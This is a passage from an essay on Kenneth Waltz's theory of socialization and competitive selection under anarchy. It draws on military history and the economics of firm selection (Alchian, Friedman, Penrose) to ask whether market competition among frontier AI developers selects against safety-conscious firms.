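# Socialization and competitive selection under anarchy: from states to AI developers

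## Anarchy, structure and the comparison of states with firms

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013) argued that a system without a ruler shapes how its members behave and fare through two processes, socialization and competitive selection. Socialization brings members into line with the norms of their group. Through competitive selection, some kinds of member prevail over others, regardless of anyone's intentions. Waltz described both processes in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism, or structural realism. This school explains relations between states mainly by the situation they share, and much less by their governments, ideologies or leaders.

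He borrowed the model for his theory from economics, arguing that states without a world government are in some respects like firms in a market. The comparison also works in reverse, so one can use what scholars have learned about pressure among states to study firms, including the small group of companies that build the most capable AI models.

### Anarchy, hierarchy and self-help

Waltz starts from the difference between politics inside a state and politics among states. Inside a state, some offices have authority over others. A minister instructs civil servants, a court can overrule the minister, and a citizen who is robbed can call the police. Waltz calls this arrangement hierarchy. Among states, none has a formal right to command the others or a formal duty to obey them. Waltz calls this anarchy. *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, a shorter restatement of his views, defines it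 as "the absence of a central monopoly of legitimate force".

The word "legitimate" matters in that definition because no government has ever had an actual monopoly of violence. Criminals and rebels use it too. A government has a recognized right to use force, and officials whose job is to stop private persons from using it. Anarchy and hierarchy in this sense describe who has authority over whom, not how much violence there is, and a hierarchy can be far bloodier than an anarchy. Waltz pointed out in 1979 that the most destructive wars of the century after Napoleon's defeat took place within states. Estimates of the dead in China's Taiping Rebellion run as high as 20 million, and the American Civil War killed some 600,000 people.

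Self-help follows from anarchy. States have no equivalent of the police to protect them, so each must see to its own safety or find allies, who may later desert it. Self-help leads to what scholars call the security dilemma, in which measures that make one state safer usually make others less safe. If a government buys tanks purely for defence, its neighbour cannot be sure that they won't be used to attack. The neighbour responds, which convinces the first government that it was right to worry. Waltz concludes that states wanting only safety can still end up in arms races and lasting mutual suspicion.

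Waltz thought that even a drastic change in weapons would not end self-help among states. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, he called nuclear weapons perhaps the greatest such change in history, but held that they left self-help in place. They changed how some states protect themselves without creating an authority above them.

### What belongs to structure and what does not

A system is made up of units, which are states in international politics and firms in a market. Structure is how the units stand in relation to one another. Waltz describes it by the ordering principle, which is either anarchy or hierarchy, the division of labour among the units, and the distribution of capabilities, meaning each unit's economic, military and other strength relative to the rest. The division of labour isn't needed to describe the structure of international politics, because states large and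 small all do much the same jobs, such as taxing, making laws and organizing defence. Anarchy has been constant, so for Waltz the structure of the international system changes only when the number of great powers changes.

He deliberately leaves everything else out of his definition of structure. Whether a state is a democracy, what its leaders believe and how friendly it is with its neighbours are facts about units or their interactions.

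Waltz cuts so much because war recurs under very different conditions. He observes that tribes, petty principalities, empires, nations and street gangs have all fought wars, as have states with every sort of economy and creed. Many historians blame the First World War on two tight and evenly matched alliances, and many blame the Second on the failure of states to form an alliance in time. If opposite conditions precede the same result, something present in both cases probably contributed to it. Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the previous generation, had attributed war partly to the human lust for power. Waltz attributes it to anarchy instead, arguing that a state of war would exist even if every state sought only its own safety.

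Because anarchy is constant, it can explain why war recurs but not why some decades see more of it than others. To explain that variation, Waltz turns to the part of structure that does vary, the distribution of capabilities, and illustrates its effect with two cases. In 1914 Austria-Hungary was Germany's one major ally and roughly its equal, so Germany could not risk losing it and had to follow when it marched. In 1956 Britain and France also tried to draw an ally into their quarrel, by presenting the United States with a fait accompli at Suez. The United States dissociated itself from the venture and put Britain under heavy financial pressure. It could do so because its security depended far less on Britain and France than theirs did on the United States. Waltz attributes the different outcomes to the positions of Germany and the United States relative to their allies. Two cases prove little,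 though, and a historian could find other differences between 1914 and 1956.

### Order without anyone who orders

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz asks how there can be order without anyone giving orders, and effects of organization where nobody has organized anything. Order in a hierarchy is easy to explain because somebody gives orders. Nobody does so in international politics, yet it shows persistent regularities, such as alliances forming against the strong and rivals coming to resemble one another.

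Waltz noticed that economists had solved a problem of the same form. People make and sell things for their own gain, and their separate actions create a market that none of them planned. Once the market exists, it constrains all of them, and no single producer can set the going price. The result can differ greatly from what the participants want. In Waltz's example, each producer would like to work less and charge more, but competition leads all of them to work harder and charge less.

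In his account, states create the international system in the same way. Each looks after itself, and their dealings with one another produce a structure that no government designed. That structure then limits what each government can do without intolerable consequences.

How much the analogy with firms can predict, however, depends on the kind of market. In a perfectly competitive market, there are so many sellers that none can influence the price. Waltz (1996) wrote in *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* that such a market leaves firms so little choice that an economist can predict their behaviour precisely without a theory of the firm. If someone invents a better mousetrap, customers buy it, and soon every mouse catcher uses one. An oligopoly has only a few large sellers, each of which can move the price and must watch the others. In 1933 Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson published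 separate books showing that in such markets neither the conduct of firms nor the outcome is determinate. Oligopolists feel the market's pressure but have some choice in how they respond, and sometimes enough power to resist it.

Waltz says oligopoly is the relevant model for his theory, which substantially qualifies his passage about producers who work harder for less. Great powers are few, and their situation is more like that of large carmakers than that of wheat farmers. We should therefore expect the system to influence their behavior without determining it, and a great power may act foolishly for a long time.

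### What Waltz assumes about states

Waltz assumes that states seek to survive, much as economists modeling a market usually assume that firms maximize profit. He calls his assumption a radical simplification, but defends it by arguing that a state must survive to achieve nearly any other goal, from conquering the world to being left alone.

Waltz's wording varies slightly. In the restatement, states want "at least to survive", while in the 1996 essay their only motive is the wish to survive. The two phrases differ less than they seem to, because both describe states as the theory models them. Waltz never claimed that a concern for survival lies behind every government action. In 1979 he expressly allowed that some states value other things more than survival and may, for instance, prefer to merge with a neighbour. The German Democratic Republic, whose parliament voted in 1990 to join the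 Federal Republic, is a later example.

Waltz (1979) does not assume that states are rational. By his account, neoclassical economists do assume that firms are, and they count on the market to eliminate any that are not. He applies the same idea of selection to states, but allows that governments may blunder, misread their rivals or act out of vanity. His argument requires only that some states do better than others, and that those that do badly either learn from the more successful ones or lose ground.

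A theorist can safely say little about what goes on inside states if those that ignore their situation usually suffer for it. If they seldom do, governments, parties and ideas can differ indefinitely, and the theory has no good reason to leave them out.

### Structure as an indirect cause

Waltz often writes that structure rewards some conduct and punishes other conduct. This figure of speech can mislead, because the rewards and penalties consist entirely of what other actors do for their own reasons. A shop that charges more than the shop next door loses customers, though no customer set out to punish it. If a state lets its army decay while its neighbours build theirs up, other states take its protests less seriously, and it may eventually lose a province. When Waltz calls structure an indirect cause, he means that only units act, and that their arrangement affects which of their acts succeed.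 He argues that structure changes behaviour in two ways, through socialization and through competition.

We therefore cannot predict an outcome just from what people want. Waltz gives the example of a bank run. A depositor who expects others to withdraw their money does best to withdraw first, even knowing that the bank would remain sound if everyone left their money in. So depositors who all want the bank to stay solvent can together cause it to fail. A depositor who leaves their money in while the others withdraw loses it and does not save the bank. Arms races have the same structure, and other kinds of race may too. For the same reason, a bad outcome is poor evidence of bad intentions.

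Because structure affects states indirectly, other causes can also influence what they do. In a 1986 reply to his critics, Waltz wrote that structures "shape and shove" but do not determine what happens. An essay on the international relations website E-IR quotes this line against those who call him a determinist. Ten years later, Waltz went further in a reply to the political scientist Colin Elman, who had argued that neorealist theories could also serve as theories of foreign policy by explaining what particular governments do. Waltz disagreed, writing that his theory can explain a state's behaviour only when external pressure outweighs the state's internal disposition, which "seldom happens".

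If structure puts pressure on states but does not determine what they do, a state that gives way confirms Waltz's theory and a state that resists does not refute it. The theory can still be tested by its prediction that states in similar positions should behave similarly despite their internal differences. Waltz's favourite example is the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposing ideologies and institutions, and Waltz describes both as isolationist by tradition, inexperienced in diplomacy and famous for acting on impulse. As the only two great powers left, both became cautious and restrained, at least in the cases that mattered most. The example is suggestive, but both countries also had nuclear weapons, which Waltz counts as a change in the units, not in the structure, so it cannot show how much of the caution came from their position. Testing such claims requires many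 units and long stretches of time.

### Where the comparison stops, and the question about AI

Waltz qualified his analogy between states and firms from the start. Firms practise self-help only "within governmentally contrived limits", such as food and drug standards, antitrust laws, rules for the sale of securities, bans on false advertising and laws against shooting a competitor. International politics comes much closer to having no limits. A market therefore resembles the state system only to the extent that a government allows self-help in it.

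The law forbids a company to destroy a rival's factory, but it also provides for bankruptcy and takeover, which are orderly ways for a company to disappear and have no close equivalent among states. Government therefore removes some of the dangers of competition and makes others routine. We need evidence on which effect is larger before concluding that competition is milder among firms than among states.

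The firms considered here are frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. There are few of them, which makes their market closer to Waltz's oligopoly than to a market of many small producers. Like other firms, they operate under laws made by others. A safety-conscious developer is one that accepts delay, cost or lost sales to lower the risk of serious harm. This is judged by conduct, so a company that holds back a finished model for another month of checks qualifies in that instance, but publishing principles without changing anything is not enough. The trait comes in degrees, and a developer can acquire it or lose it.

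Does market competition select against safety-conscious developers? If so, is that selection stronger than selection among states under anarchy?

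## Socialization: conformity to norms and imitation of success

Waltz introduces socialization with George and Martha, the married couple in Edward Albee's play *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*, who spend a night tormenting each other in front of their guests. Each responds to the other's last insult and provokes the next, so it makes little sense to ask which of them is causing the quarrel. Waltz says that together they have created a condition that neither can control alone. Someone who knew each of them well but had never seen them together could not have predicted the evening. An arms race can trap two governments in the same way.

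Waltz then moves from the pair to the group. Most teenagers in a school dress alike, although nobody orders them to and many parents try to talk them out of it. Groups develop such norms without anyone imposing them. Members praise those who conform, copy those they admire, and ridicule deviants, who then either conform or leave, so the group stays uniform. He concludes that socialization reduces variety, and that the members of a group differ more than their behaviour suggests.

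Waltz's claim about socialization concerns only behaviour, since a teenager can wear a fashion and still hate it. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), calls this version of socialization thin because norms affect what states do, but not what they want or what they take themselves to be. Wendt is a leading constructivist, meaning he holds that shared ideas largely make up the interests and identities of states. He attributes the thinness to Waltz's view of structure. If structure consists of armies and economies, it is hard to see how it could change anything about a state except its conduct.

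The article *Kenneth Waltz is not a neorealist (and why that matters)* lists the materialist reading of Waltz among several common misreadings, and Fiammenghi replies to Wendt that Waltz knew that international systems are "cultural". The passage about teenagers partly supports this view because fashion is social, but the teenagers it describes could conform without changing their minds.

### Where imitation belongs

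Waltz is less clear about whether imitation of the successful belongs to socialization or to competition. In his description of groups, members emulate their heroes, which makes imitation part of socialization. Two pages later, he says that competition pushes actors toward the "socially most acceptable and successful practices", which makes imitation part of competition. The phrase also combines two standards, since a practice can be acceptable without being successful, or successful without being acceptable. Fifty pages on, when he discusses actual states, he presents the copying of a victorious army as an effect of competition. He then turns to socialization, which he illustrates with a government that follows common diplomatic practice against its own inclinations.

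In Rendall's reading of Waltz (*Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, 2022), competition eliminates the unfit, and socialization leads actors to imitate the successful. He equates socialization with what the economist Armen Alchian called imitation in a 1950 article on how markets select firms. Wendt equates Waltz's socialization with cultural selection, a wider term that covers both imitation and social learning. Unlike natural selection, which works through actors' survival and reproduction, cultural selection works through what they notice and decide.

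Wendt and Rendall have good reason to draw the line where they do, because it separates what happens in the minds of decision-makers from what happens to states regardless of what anyone thinks. But it also puts two quite different motives under one heading. A government might buy machine guns to avoid another defeat by a neighbour that used them, and dress its ambassadors in tailcoats to fit in with other diplomats.

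The term "socialization" is clearer if reserved for conformity to a group's norms. Imitation, or emulation, means copying the practices of those who did well, and is better treated as a separate process. Imitation also differs from competitive selection. Competition often motivates imitation, but the imitator survives and changes its practices, whereas selection can alter the mix of traits even if no unit changes.

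Imitation can also transform a population much faster than natural selection. Wendt points out that natural selection takes many generations, while imitation takes only as long as a success takes to become visible. Imitation can even spread a trait while the state that invented it declines. Rendall says that states pass on their traits by "having babies", such as colonies, or by "having students", and that students matter more. His example is modern nationalism, which helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe. Germany copied it, unified, and eclipsed France.

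However, norms affect what counts as success. Wendt distinguishes material success (wealth or power) from success in status (prestige), and argues that a culture sets the standard for both. Conquering other states once brought a government glory but now makes it a pariah. Cultural standards matter less for judging success in battle, where the loser is usually clear, than for judging things like schools and constitutions.

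### Waltz's own cases

Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866 and France in the war of 1870–71. Observers gave much of the credit to Prussia's general staff, a corps of specially trained officers who planned mobilization and railway timetables in peacetime and advised commanders in the field. Waltz writes that the major continental powers and Japan quickly imitated the system. Britain and the United States did not, and he attributes this to their being outside the immediate arena of competition.

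Japan is a particularly good example for Waltz. Its army had French instructors, but after France's defeat it brought in a Prussian major, Jakob Meckel, in 1885. The two exceptions, the United States and Britain, are less clear-cut than Waltz suggests, because both eventually imitated Prussia. The United States created a general staff in 1903, after a badly organized campaign in Cuba, and Britain followed in 1906, after early defeats in South Africa by the much weaker Boers. Their own embarrassment apparently prompted these changes as much as Prussia's example did. Britain had also begun to worry about Germany by then, which fits Waltz's explanation.

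His second case is Germany's naval buildup. At the turn of the century Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz persuaded Germany to build a fleet of battleships, arguing that it could challenge Britain only with ships and a doctrine like Britain's. Germany did imitate Britain, but it may not have gained anything by doing so. Britain outbuilt it and drew closer to France and Russia, and the German battle fleet then spent most of the First World War in harbour while submarines did far more damage to British shipping. Even a state under strong pressure from a rival need not imitate it. The state can also respond by offsetting, which means countering the rival's strength with something different.

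Waltz deliberately picks an unlikely case to illustrate socialization, the early Soviet Union. The Bolsheviks preached world revolution and rejected diplomatic conventions. Leon Trotsky, their first head of foreign affairs, expected to issue some proclamations and then shut the ministry. But by 1922 Lenin was sending Georgy Chicherin to an international conference at Genoa with the advice to "avoid big words". Chicherin, who dressed like an old-school diplomat, signed the Treaty of Rapallo with Germany, an ideological enemy that was, like Soviet Russia, diplomatically isolated.

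The Bolsheviks conformed within five years, against their declared wishes, because Soviet Russia needed trade and diplomatic recognition. Ridicule had little to do with it, and Waltz himself says that the country felt the pressures of competition. In Wendt's account of how deeply states absorb norms, a state may comply because others force it to, because compliance serves its interests, or because it accepts the norm as legitimate. Compliance tends to be least stable in the first case and most stable in the third. Soviet compliance at Genoa was thin socialization in Wendt's sense. It evidently served Soviet interests, and the Communist International, which Moscow had founded in 1919 to promote revolution abroad, continued that work until 1943.

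Waltz adds that nonconformist states come into line at a pace that depends on how involved they are in the system. That is plausible, but unless someone measures involvement beforehand, he can explain away any state that doesn't conform by saying it wasn't involved enough. He also has only three cases, which he chose himself.

### German training and German helmets in South America

Resende-Santos's *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007) tries to extend Waltz's theory to explain why countries copy one another's military systems. It examines Argentina, Brazil and Chile in the decades after the Franco-Prussian War. All three hired or learned from European officers and copied their methods of conscription and training, their officer schools and their general staffs. They also adopted some German military dress, including the spiked helmet in Chile.

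Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009) quotes part of the historian Andrew Kirkendall's review of the book. Kirkendall agrees that Prussia's victory over the much-admired French army prompted the copying. The three countries had already adopted British naval practices, so they seem to have copied whichever power was best in each field. He considers the book's main achievement to be showing how far each government acted out of fear of the other two.

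Argentina's response to Chile's military reforms suggests that the pressure to imitate is real but slow. Chile, which had recently beaten Peru and Bolivia in the War of the Pacific, hired the German officer Emil Körner in 1885 and began to reform its army. Argentina disputed a long border with Chile and eventually followed, but only after relying on its old army for about another decade. Resende-Santos, in the chapter *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*, says that lack of money was not the reason for the delay. In 1896 Argentina's war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, warned that a country could no longer improvise an army, and two years later the journalist Ernesto Quesada attacked the government's "negligence" in the face of the "Chilean hordes".

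There are also domestic explanations for military emulation. *O Exército Brasileiro e a emulação dos modelos francês e estaduniense* (2016), an article on the Brazilian army's later turn to French and American models, contrasts Resende-Santos's international approach with an earlier comparison by Frederick Nunn, who focused on these armies' role in domestic politics. German training benefited officers whether or not Chile was dangerous, because it made them professionals with a claim to larger budgets. Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Militaries* (2009) includes Kirkendall's remark that reforms introduced by civilian governments weakened civilian authority over the military in the long run. A government that copies a foreign army to protect itself from its neighbours may therefore increase the threat from its own generals.

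The helmets are harder for a neorealist to explain. They did not improve a soldier's chances in battle, and the German army began replacing them with steel ones in 1916. Cadets at the Chilean military academy still parade in the older helmets.

### Conformity for the sake of legitimacy

Sociologists have an explanation that easily fits the helmets. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) asked why organizations in the same field become so alike. They accepted that competition has this effect in some markets, but argued that organizations also compete for legitimacy, meaning acceptance as the proper kind of organization. They described three sources of pressure to become alike.

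Coercive pressure comes from governments and other organizations that an organization depends on, as when a charity adopts its main donor's accounting rules. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who don't know what works copy organizations that look successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, because people who attended similar schools and read the same journals tend to set up the same kind of department wherever they work.

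Conformity and imitation need not improve performance. DiMaggio and Powell describe a public television station that reorganized itself into divisions, as large companies do. Its executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient, and it duplicated some services, but they thought it would show the companies they dealt with that the station was becoming more businesslike.

John Meyer, John Boli, George Thomas and Francisco Ramirez (1997) applied similar reasoning to states in *World Society and the Nation-State*. They imagine that explorers discover an unknown society on a remote island, and predict that it would soon have a government with the usual ministries, a constitution, a school curriculum, official statistics and a seat at the United Nations. The islanders would have lived without these things before and would face no enemy, but they would adopt them because international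 organizations and experts promote a worldwide model of what a country has. Meyer and his colleagues expect many such institutions to exist largely on paper, because a poor country can adopt a constitutional right to education faster than it can build schools. Wendt cites their work as evidence that states rapidly became more similar in form in the late twentieth century without material incentives tied to survival.

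These accounts contain little about who does the socializing. The political scientist Cameron Thies argues that established states try to guide new ones into roles, such as ally, regional power or peacekeeper. He borrows the idea from social psychology and thinks it can supply mechanisms that large theories like neorealism often lack. His *International Socialisation Processes v. Israeli National Role Conceptions* models the process as a kind of game in which a state finds its role by interacting with others.

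A state's role depends on other states as well as on itself. In 1793 the United States declared itself neutral in the war between Britain and France, but Britain seized its merchant ships and the French envoy fitted out privateers in its ports. Wendt goes further with his idea of social learning, in which a state gradually comes to see itself as others treat it. A government that its neighbours consistently treat as an enemy may become one. Socialization of this kind changes a state's aims as well as its conduct, which goes well beyond anything in Waltz.

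### What would tell the two explanations apart

Both explanations predict that states will grow alike, so similarity between them is not evidence for one over the other. But their predictions differ on which states copy, what they copy and when they stop. If states copy to keep up with rivals, the most threatened should copy first and most thoroughly. States should also adapt what they borrow to their own circumstances, and drop a model when the states using it start to lose. If states copy to count as proper states, adoption should have little to do with threat or need, and they should keep up forms that do nothing for them.

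Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) ran a test of this kind on American cities that introduced civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Where state law did not require the reform, a city's size, share of immigrants and other features helped predict early adoption, but were much less useful for predicting later adoption. The first cities seem to have adopted the rules to solve a problem, and later ones because respectable cities were expected to have them. So both explanations can be right about the same reform at different times.

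The evidence from South America is similarly mixed. The order in which the armies reformed supports the rivalry explanation. So does Brazil's change of model. Its army had sent officers to train in Germany before the First World War, but hired a French mission in 1919, after Germany had lost. Chile kept the helmets after the same defeat, which looks like attachment to a tradition. But I would not count the original purchase of the helmets as strong evidence for legitimacy. A government that can't tell which part of the Prussian system wins wars has some reason to copy all of it, including the helmets, which are cheap. DiMaggio and Powell's mimetic pressure is ambiguous for the same reason, since a sensible competitor that is unsure what works would also copy an apparently successful organization.

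States for which military rivalry hardly matters provide a cleaner test. For *War, Selection, and Micro-States* (2015), Jason Sharman did fieldwork in Nauru (about 12,000 inhabitants), St Kitts and Nevis (about 50,000) and the Seychelles (little more than 100,000). None of them could make itself safe from a determined great power by reorganizing its government, so they should have little military reason to imitate other states. If competition were the main cause of similarity among states, these three should be among the most unusual. Sharman found that their institutions resemble those of much larger states, which he attributes to conformity to shared expectations of what a state should be.

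Two things complicate this conclusion. First, some of the pressure on very small states is coercion. In 2000 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, put Nauru and St Kitts and Nevis on its first blacklist. A government that rewrites its banking laws to get off such a list is responding to a threat, even if not a military one. Second, micro-states don't copy everything. Armed forces are among the most standard attributes of a state, but Nauru has none and relies on Australia for its defence, evidently partly because of the cost.

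### Can states learn from success?

Sharman also disputes the realist account. Imitation keeps states competitive only if they can work out what succeeds and then do it. He sets out five conditions for this kind of learning: frequent feedback, slow change, simple causes, incentives to learn and the ability to act on the lesson. Firms are a useful comparison for each condition.

Compared with firms, states are at their greatest disadvantage in getting feedback. A supermarket that raises its prices can see the effect within days, and can try the higher price in one town first. An army's most important feedback comes from war against a serious opponent, and no two European great powers fought each other between 1871 and 1914. But firms may be no better than general staffs at learning about rare safety risks, because they get frequent feedback on sales and little on disasters. A company that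 skimps on precautions against a once-in-fifty-years accident may get decades of evidence that the precautions were a waste of money.

When conditions change quickly, a lesson can be out of date by the time anyone applies it. European officers had studied the battles of 1870 for more than forty years when they sent infantry against machine guns in 1914. This risk depends more on the industry than on whether the actor is a firm or a state. A cement maker can rely on what worked ten years ago, but a company in a young, fast-changing technology may have about as much trouble learning from the past as those officers did.

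The third condition is that the causes of success should be simple enough to identify. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, a popular explanation was that the Prussian schoolmaster had beaten the Austrian one. Others credited the needle gun, a breech-loading rifle that fired several times faster than Austria's muzzle-loaders. Four years later, the French had the better rifle and lost. This was evidence against the needle gun explanation, but the staff, the railways, the artillery, conscription and French blunders all remained possible explanations. Business success can be just as hard to explain, although firms have more cases to compare and can change one thing at a time more easily than a country can.

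The people in charge must also want to learn. Rendall notes that rulers' interests may diverge from those of their states. A ruler who fears a coup, for example, has a reason not to want a highly competent army. Managers also have their own goals, which is one reason economists came to doubt that firms maximize profit. Still, owners can dismiss a manager who loses money, and many managers hold shares, whereas a dictator can lose ground to foreign rivals for decades and remain in office until he dies.

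Finally, whoever learns the lesson must be able to act on it. *From Offsetting to Emulation* (Dall'Agnol, 2022) examines the Russian military reform that began in 2008, the largest since the creation of the Red Army in 1918. Attempts in 1992, 1997 and 2003 had failed to transform the armed forces, so a government can try repeatedly over a decade and a half and achieve little. Companies can usually reorganize faster, hire people from a rival or buy the rival. But organizational ecologists, who study populations of firms, think that established organizations rarely change their core habits and that industries change mainly because new firms replace old ones.

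On the whole, firms meet Sharman's conditions better than states do, most clearly on feedback. A realist can answer that this comparison underrates states, because they also learn from others' wars. Chile, for example, drew conclusions from the battle of Sedan, where Prussia captured the French emperor in 1870, without having fought there. States may learn more from one spectacular defeat than firms do from a hundred quarterly reports. As for the micro-states, Waltz's theory is mainly about great powers, and he expected countries on the margins to feel little competitive pressure. I find this convincing for Nauru but less so for Argentina, which had a dangerous neighbour and a visible model and still waited ten years.

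A realist can also reply that states do not have to learn well, as long as the worst blunderers lose ground. But then imitation is no longer the main source of order, and the theory depends on how badly competition hurts states that fail to learn.

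## Competitive selection: how a system sorts actors without anyone choosing

Competition can change a population even if none of its members learns anything. Economists worked out how in the mid-twentieth century, while debating whether businessmen behave as textbooks assume.

### The idea in economics

In the textbook model, a firm maximizes profit by expanding until making one more item would cost as much as the item brings in. In 1939 the economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs. The dispute was still going in 1946, when Richard Lester denied that managers make the textbook's calculations and Fritz Machlup maintained that they do.

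Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could use their tools whichever side of the dispute was right. According to Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, Alchian thought of the argument while teaching a class about the dispute, but considered it too obvious to publish until his colleague Stephen Enke urged him to write it down.

Alchian starts from uncertainty. A manager choosing between two plans can't know in advance which will bring the higher profit, because each has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. But a firm's survival still depends on whether it makes a profit, whatever its managers intended. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, not match a perfect one, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs.

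He asks us to imagine thousands of travellers who leave Chicago by roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, even though the travellers don't know. If the petrol stations then move to another road, the traffic moves too, without any driver changing route, because the drivers stranded on that road can set off again.

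Enke made the same point in 1951 with houseflies, in a passage that Rendall quotes. If some flies are inside a warm house on a cold night, we don't credit them with unusual intelligence, because equally clever flies are dying outside. Enke thought surviving entrepreneurs had likewise done something satisfactory, though not necessarily the best thing or for the right reason.

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) used selection to defend the textbook theory of the firm. He gave little weight to surveys of businessmen, comparing them to asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives. He argued that a firm may act from habit or by chance. If its conduct matches what a well-informed profit-maximizer would do, it prospers and can expand. Otherwise it loses resources and survives only if outsiders supply more. He concluded that economists may assume that firms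 behave as if they maximized their returns.

This goes further than Alchian did. He warned that the most successful action is only the best of those somebody actually tried, and a better one may have gone untried. If no traveller happens to take the road with petrol, they all run out of fuel. Selection gives us reason to expect that survivors are better suited to their circumstances than the competitors they beat, but much less reason to think they are close to the best possible.

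In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz illustrates the argument with shoe stores, which tend to cluster in one part of a town. Customers like to compare shoes before they buy, so a store near its competitors draws more of them than an isolated one. Some owners may have chosen the location for this reason, while others may simply have found cheap premises there. Either way, isolated stores are more likely to close, so the stores end up clustered without anyone planning it. Rendall finds it remarkable that the book does not cite Alchian, Enke or Friedman, since their influence on it is unmistakable.

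### Predicting the mix and not the member

Older realists had often assumed that governments were rational and acted as single units, but by the 1970s many scholars doubted both assumptions. Waltz used selection to get around this problem, which economists had faced before him. If the system weeds out or demotes imprudent states, a theorist can predict prudence among the leading powers without claiming that any particular government is prudent.

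In an example of Alchian's, wages rise, and every manager in an industry tells a researcher that he will not change the size of his workforce. Even if all the managers are telling the truth, firms that already used more machines and fewer workers now have a cost advantage and are more likely to survive. The industry ends up using less labour for each machine, although no firm has changed its methods. A researcher who only interviewed managers would have predicted no effect.

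The prediction is about the population, and Alchian says explicitly that it need not hold for any single firm. Similarly, one reckless state that prospers does not refute Waltz's theory, but the theory becomes doubtful if reckless states prosper as often as careful ones.

Critics sometimes call such reasoning circular, because if "fit" just means "surviving", the claim that the fit survive is empty. Rendall replies that fitness is a propensity, not a result. A lion may catch the faster of two gazelles by luck, but that doesn't make the slower one fitter. The reply holds only if the theorist can identify the useful trait, such as speed, without looking at which gazelle got away. This is harder with states, because historians usually know who won a war before they look for the reasons.

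### What the argument assumes

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Units differ in some trait.
2. Each unit keeps its version of the trait for a fairly long time.
3. The trait affects how well units do.
4. Units that do well survive more often or grow larger.
5. Circumstances stay much the same for long enough that the differences add up.

If any of these premises is false, competition will not sort the units by that trait, though it can still be unpleasant for everyone. There are serious objections to each premise.

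**Units differ.** Imitation tends to remove the differences that selection needs. Once every army has a general staff, having one no longer gives any of them an advantage. Alchian's answer is that people copy badly, so a firm trying to imitate a successful rival may stumble on something better, which others then copy. Newcomers also bring new methods. Both sources of variety are more plentiful among several hundred firms than among half a dozen great powers, which may never try the most effective policy.

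**Units keep the trait.** In 1964 the economist Sidney Winter pointed out a problem with Friedman's claim that firms could act by chance. If a firm picks its prices at random every year, it may pick well one year and grow, but it will pick again the next year, so its growth does not spread the good price. Alchian's travellers avoid this problem only because each stays on the road he first chose. Winter and Richard Nelson later argued that real firms are more like the travellers, since large organizations repeat the same routines from year to year.

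The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that people run firms and can change them on purpose. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, describes this as central to her criticism of Alchian. A businessman, unlike a plant, can decide to become something different, and Penrose argued that a theory that omits such decisions omits a main cause of what firms do. Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on biology. Levallois reports that an early draft contained no biological comparison and that Alchian added one because readers thought it would help. His reply addresses the biological analogy but not Penrose's point about deliberate decisions. An economist can accept that point and still ask how much of a change in an industry came from firms changing what they do and how much from some firms outgrowing others.

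**The trait affects success.** Luck can look like merit. Alchian borrows an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost his lead. Most pairs finish within minutes, but Alchian says that about a hundred will still be playing after ten years, and a dozen after a thousand years if their heirs continue the game. (The exact figures are nearer 80 and 8.) Someone who saw only the remaining pairs might think they were skilled at tossing coins. A firm's survival for a century is therefore poor evidence of good management unless we know how many firms started alongside it and what risks they took.

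Location can mislead in the same way. In 1940 Germany invaded Belgium and Norway but not Switzerland or Sweden. The legal scholar John Setear, whom Rendall quotes, doubts that the Swiss and Swedes had conducted their foreign policies so much more skillfully than the Belgians and Norwegians. Over many cases, luck and location should roughly cancel out, unless they are correlated with the trait in question. But international politics has few great powers and few great wars, so they may not have cancelled out there.

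**Success changes survival or size.** Penrose doubted that competition among firms is ever as severe as the analogy with nature requires. A cod lays millions of eggs, so nearly all of its offspring must die young. Nothing comparable makes people found more firms than a market can hold, and Penrose saw no sign that only the best-adapted firms survive. One can add that competition among firms is often fierce because many people want to make money, so an economist who assumes fierce competition is relying on motives again without saying so.

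Alchian can reply that firms compete against their actual rivals, so selection doesn't require any particular standard of performance. That is true, but a less efficient firm suffers only if there is some penalty for falling behind. In a growing market with plenty of customers, a badly run firm may stay profitable for decades. It can even lose money for years if investors or a government cover the losses, as Friedman's remark about outside resources allows. A better reply is that selection doesn't need to be severe if it has enough time, because small differences in growth accumulate, and the time required can be calculated.

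**Circumstances change slowly enough.** Circumstances have to change more slowly than selection works. When the petrol moves to another road, the drivers on the old road lose their advantage. If it moves every hour, no road gives a lasting advantage and the traffic never settles. A trait that brings a large advantage can spread even in a fairly unsettled world, because selection works faster on it. Alchian thought that rapid change also spoils trial and error, since a manager can't tell whether profits rose because of his new policy or something else that happened that year. The spread of a trait can itself change the circumstances. The tenth shoe store on a street may gain from the other nine, while the fortieth might do better across town.

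Penrose also worried about how such theories affect their readers. She wrote that comparing business with nature gives the growth of firms an air of "naturalness" and even inevitability. She had in mind people like John D. Rockefeller, who likened a large business to a prize rose that a gardener can grow only by sacrificing the buds around it. But Alchian's theory does not imply that winners deserve to win, and what it takes to win in a market depends partly on laws that people can change. Levallois notes that Penrose later praised the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics.

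### Elimination and selection for rank

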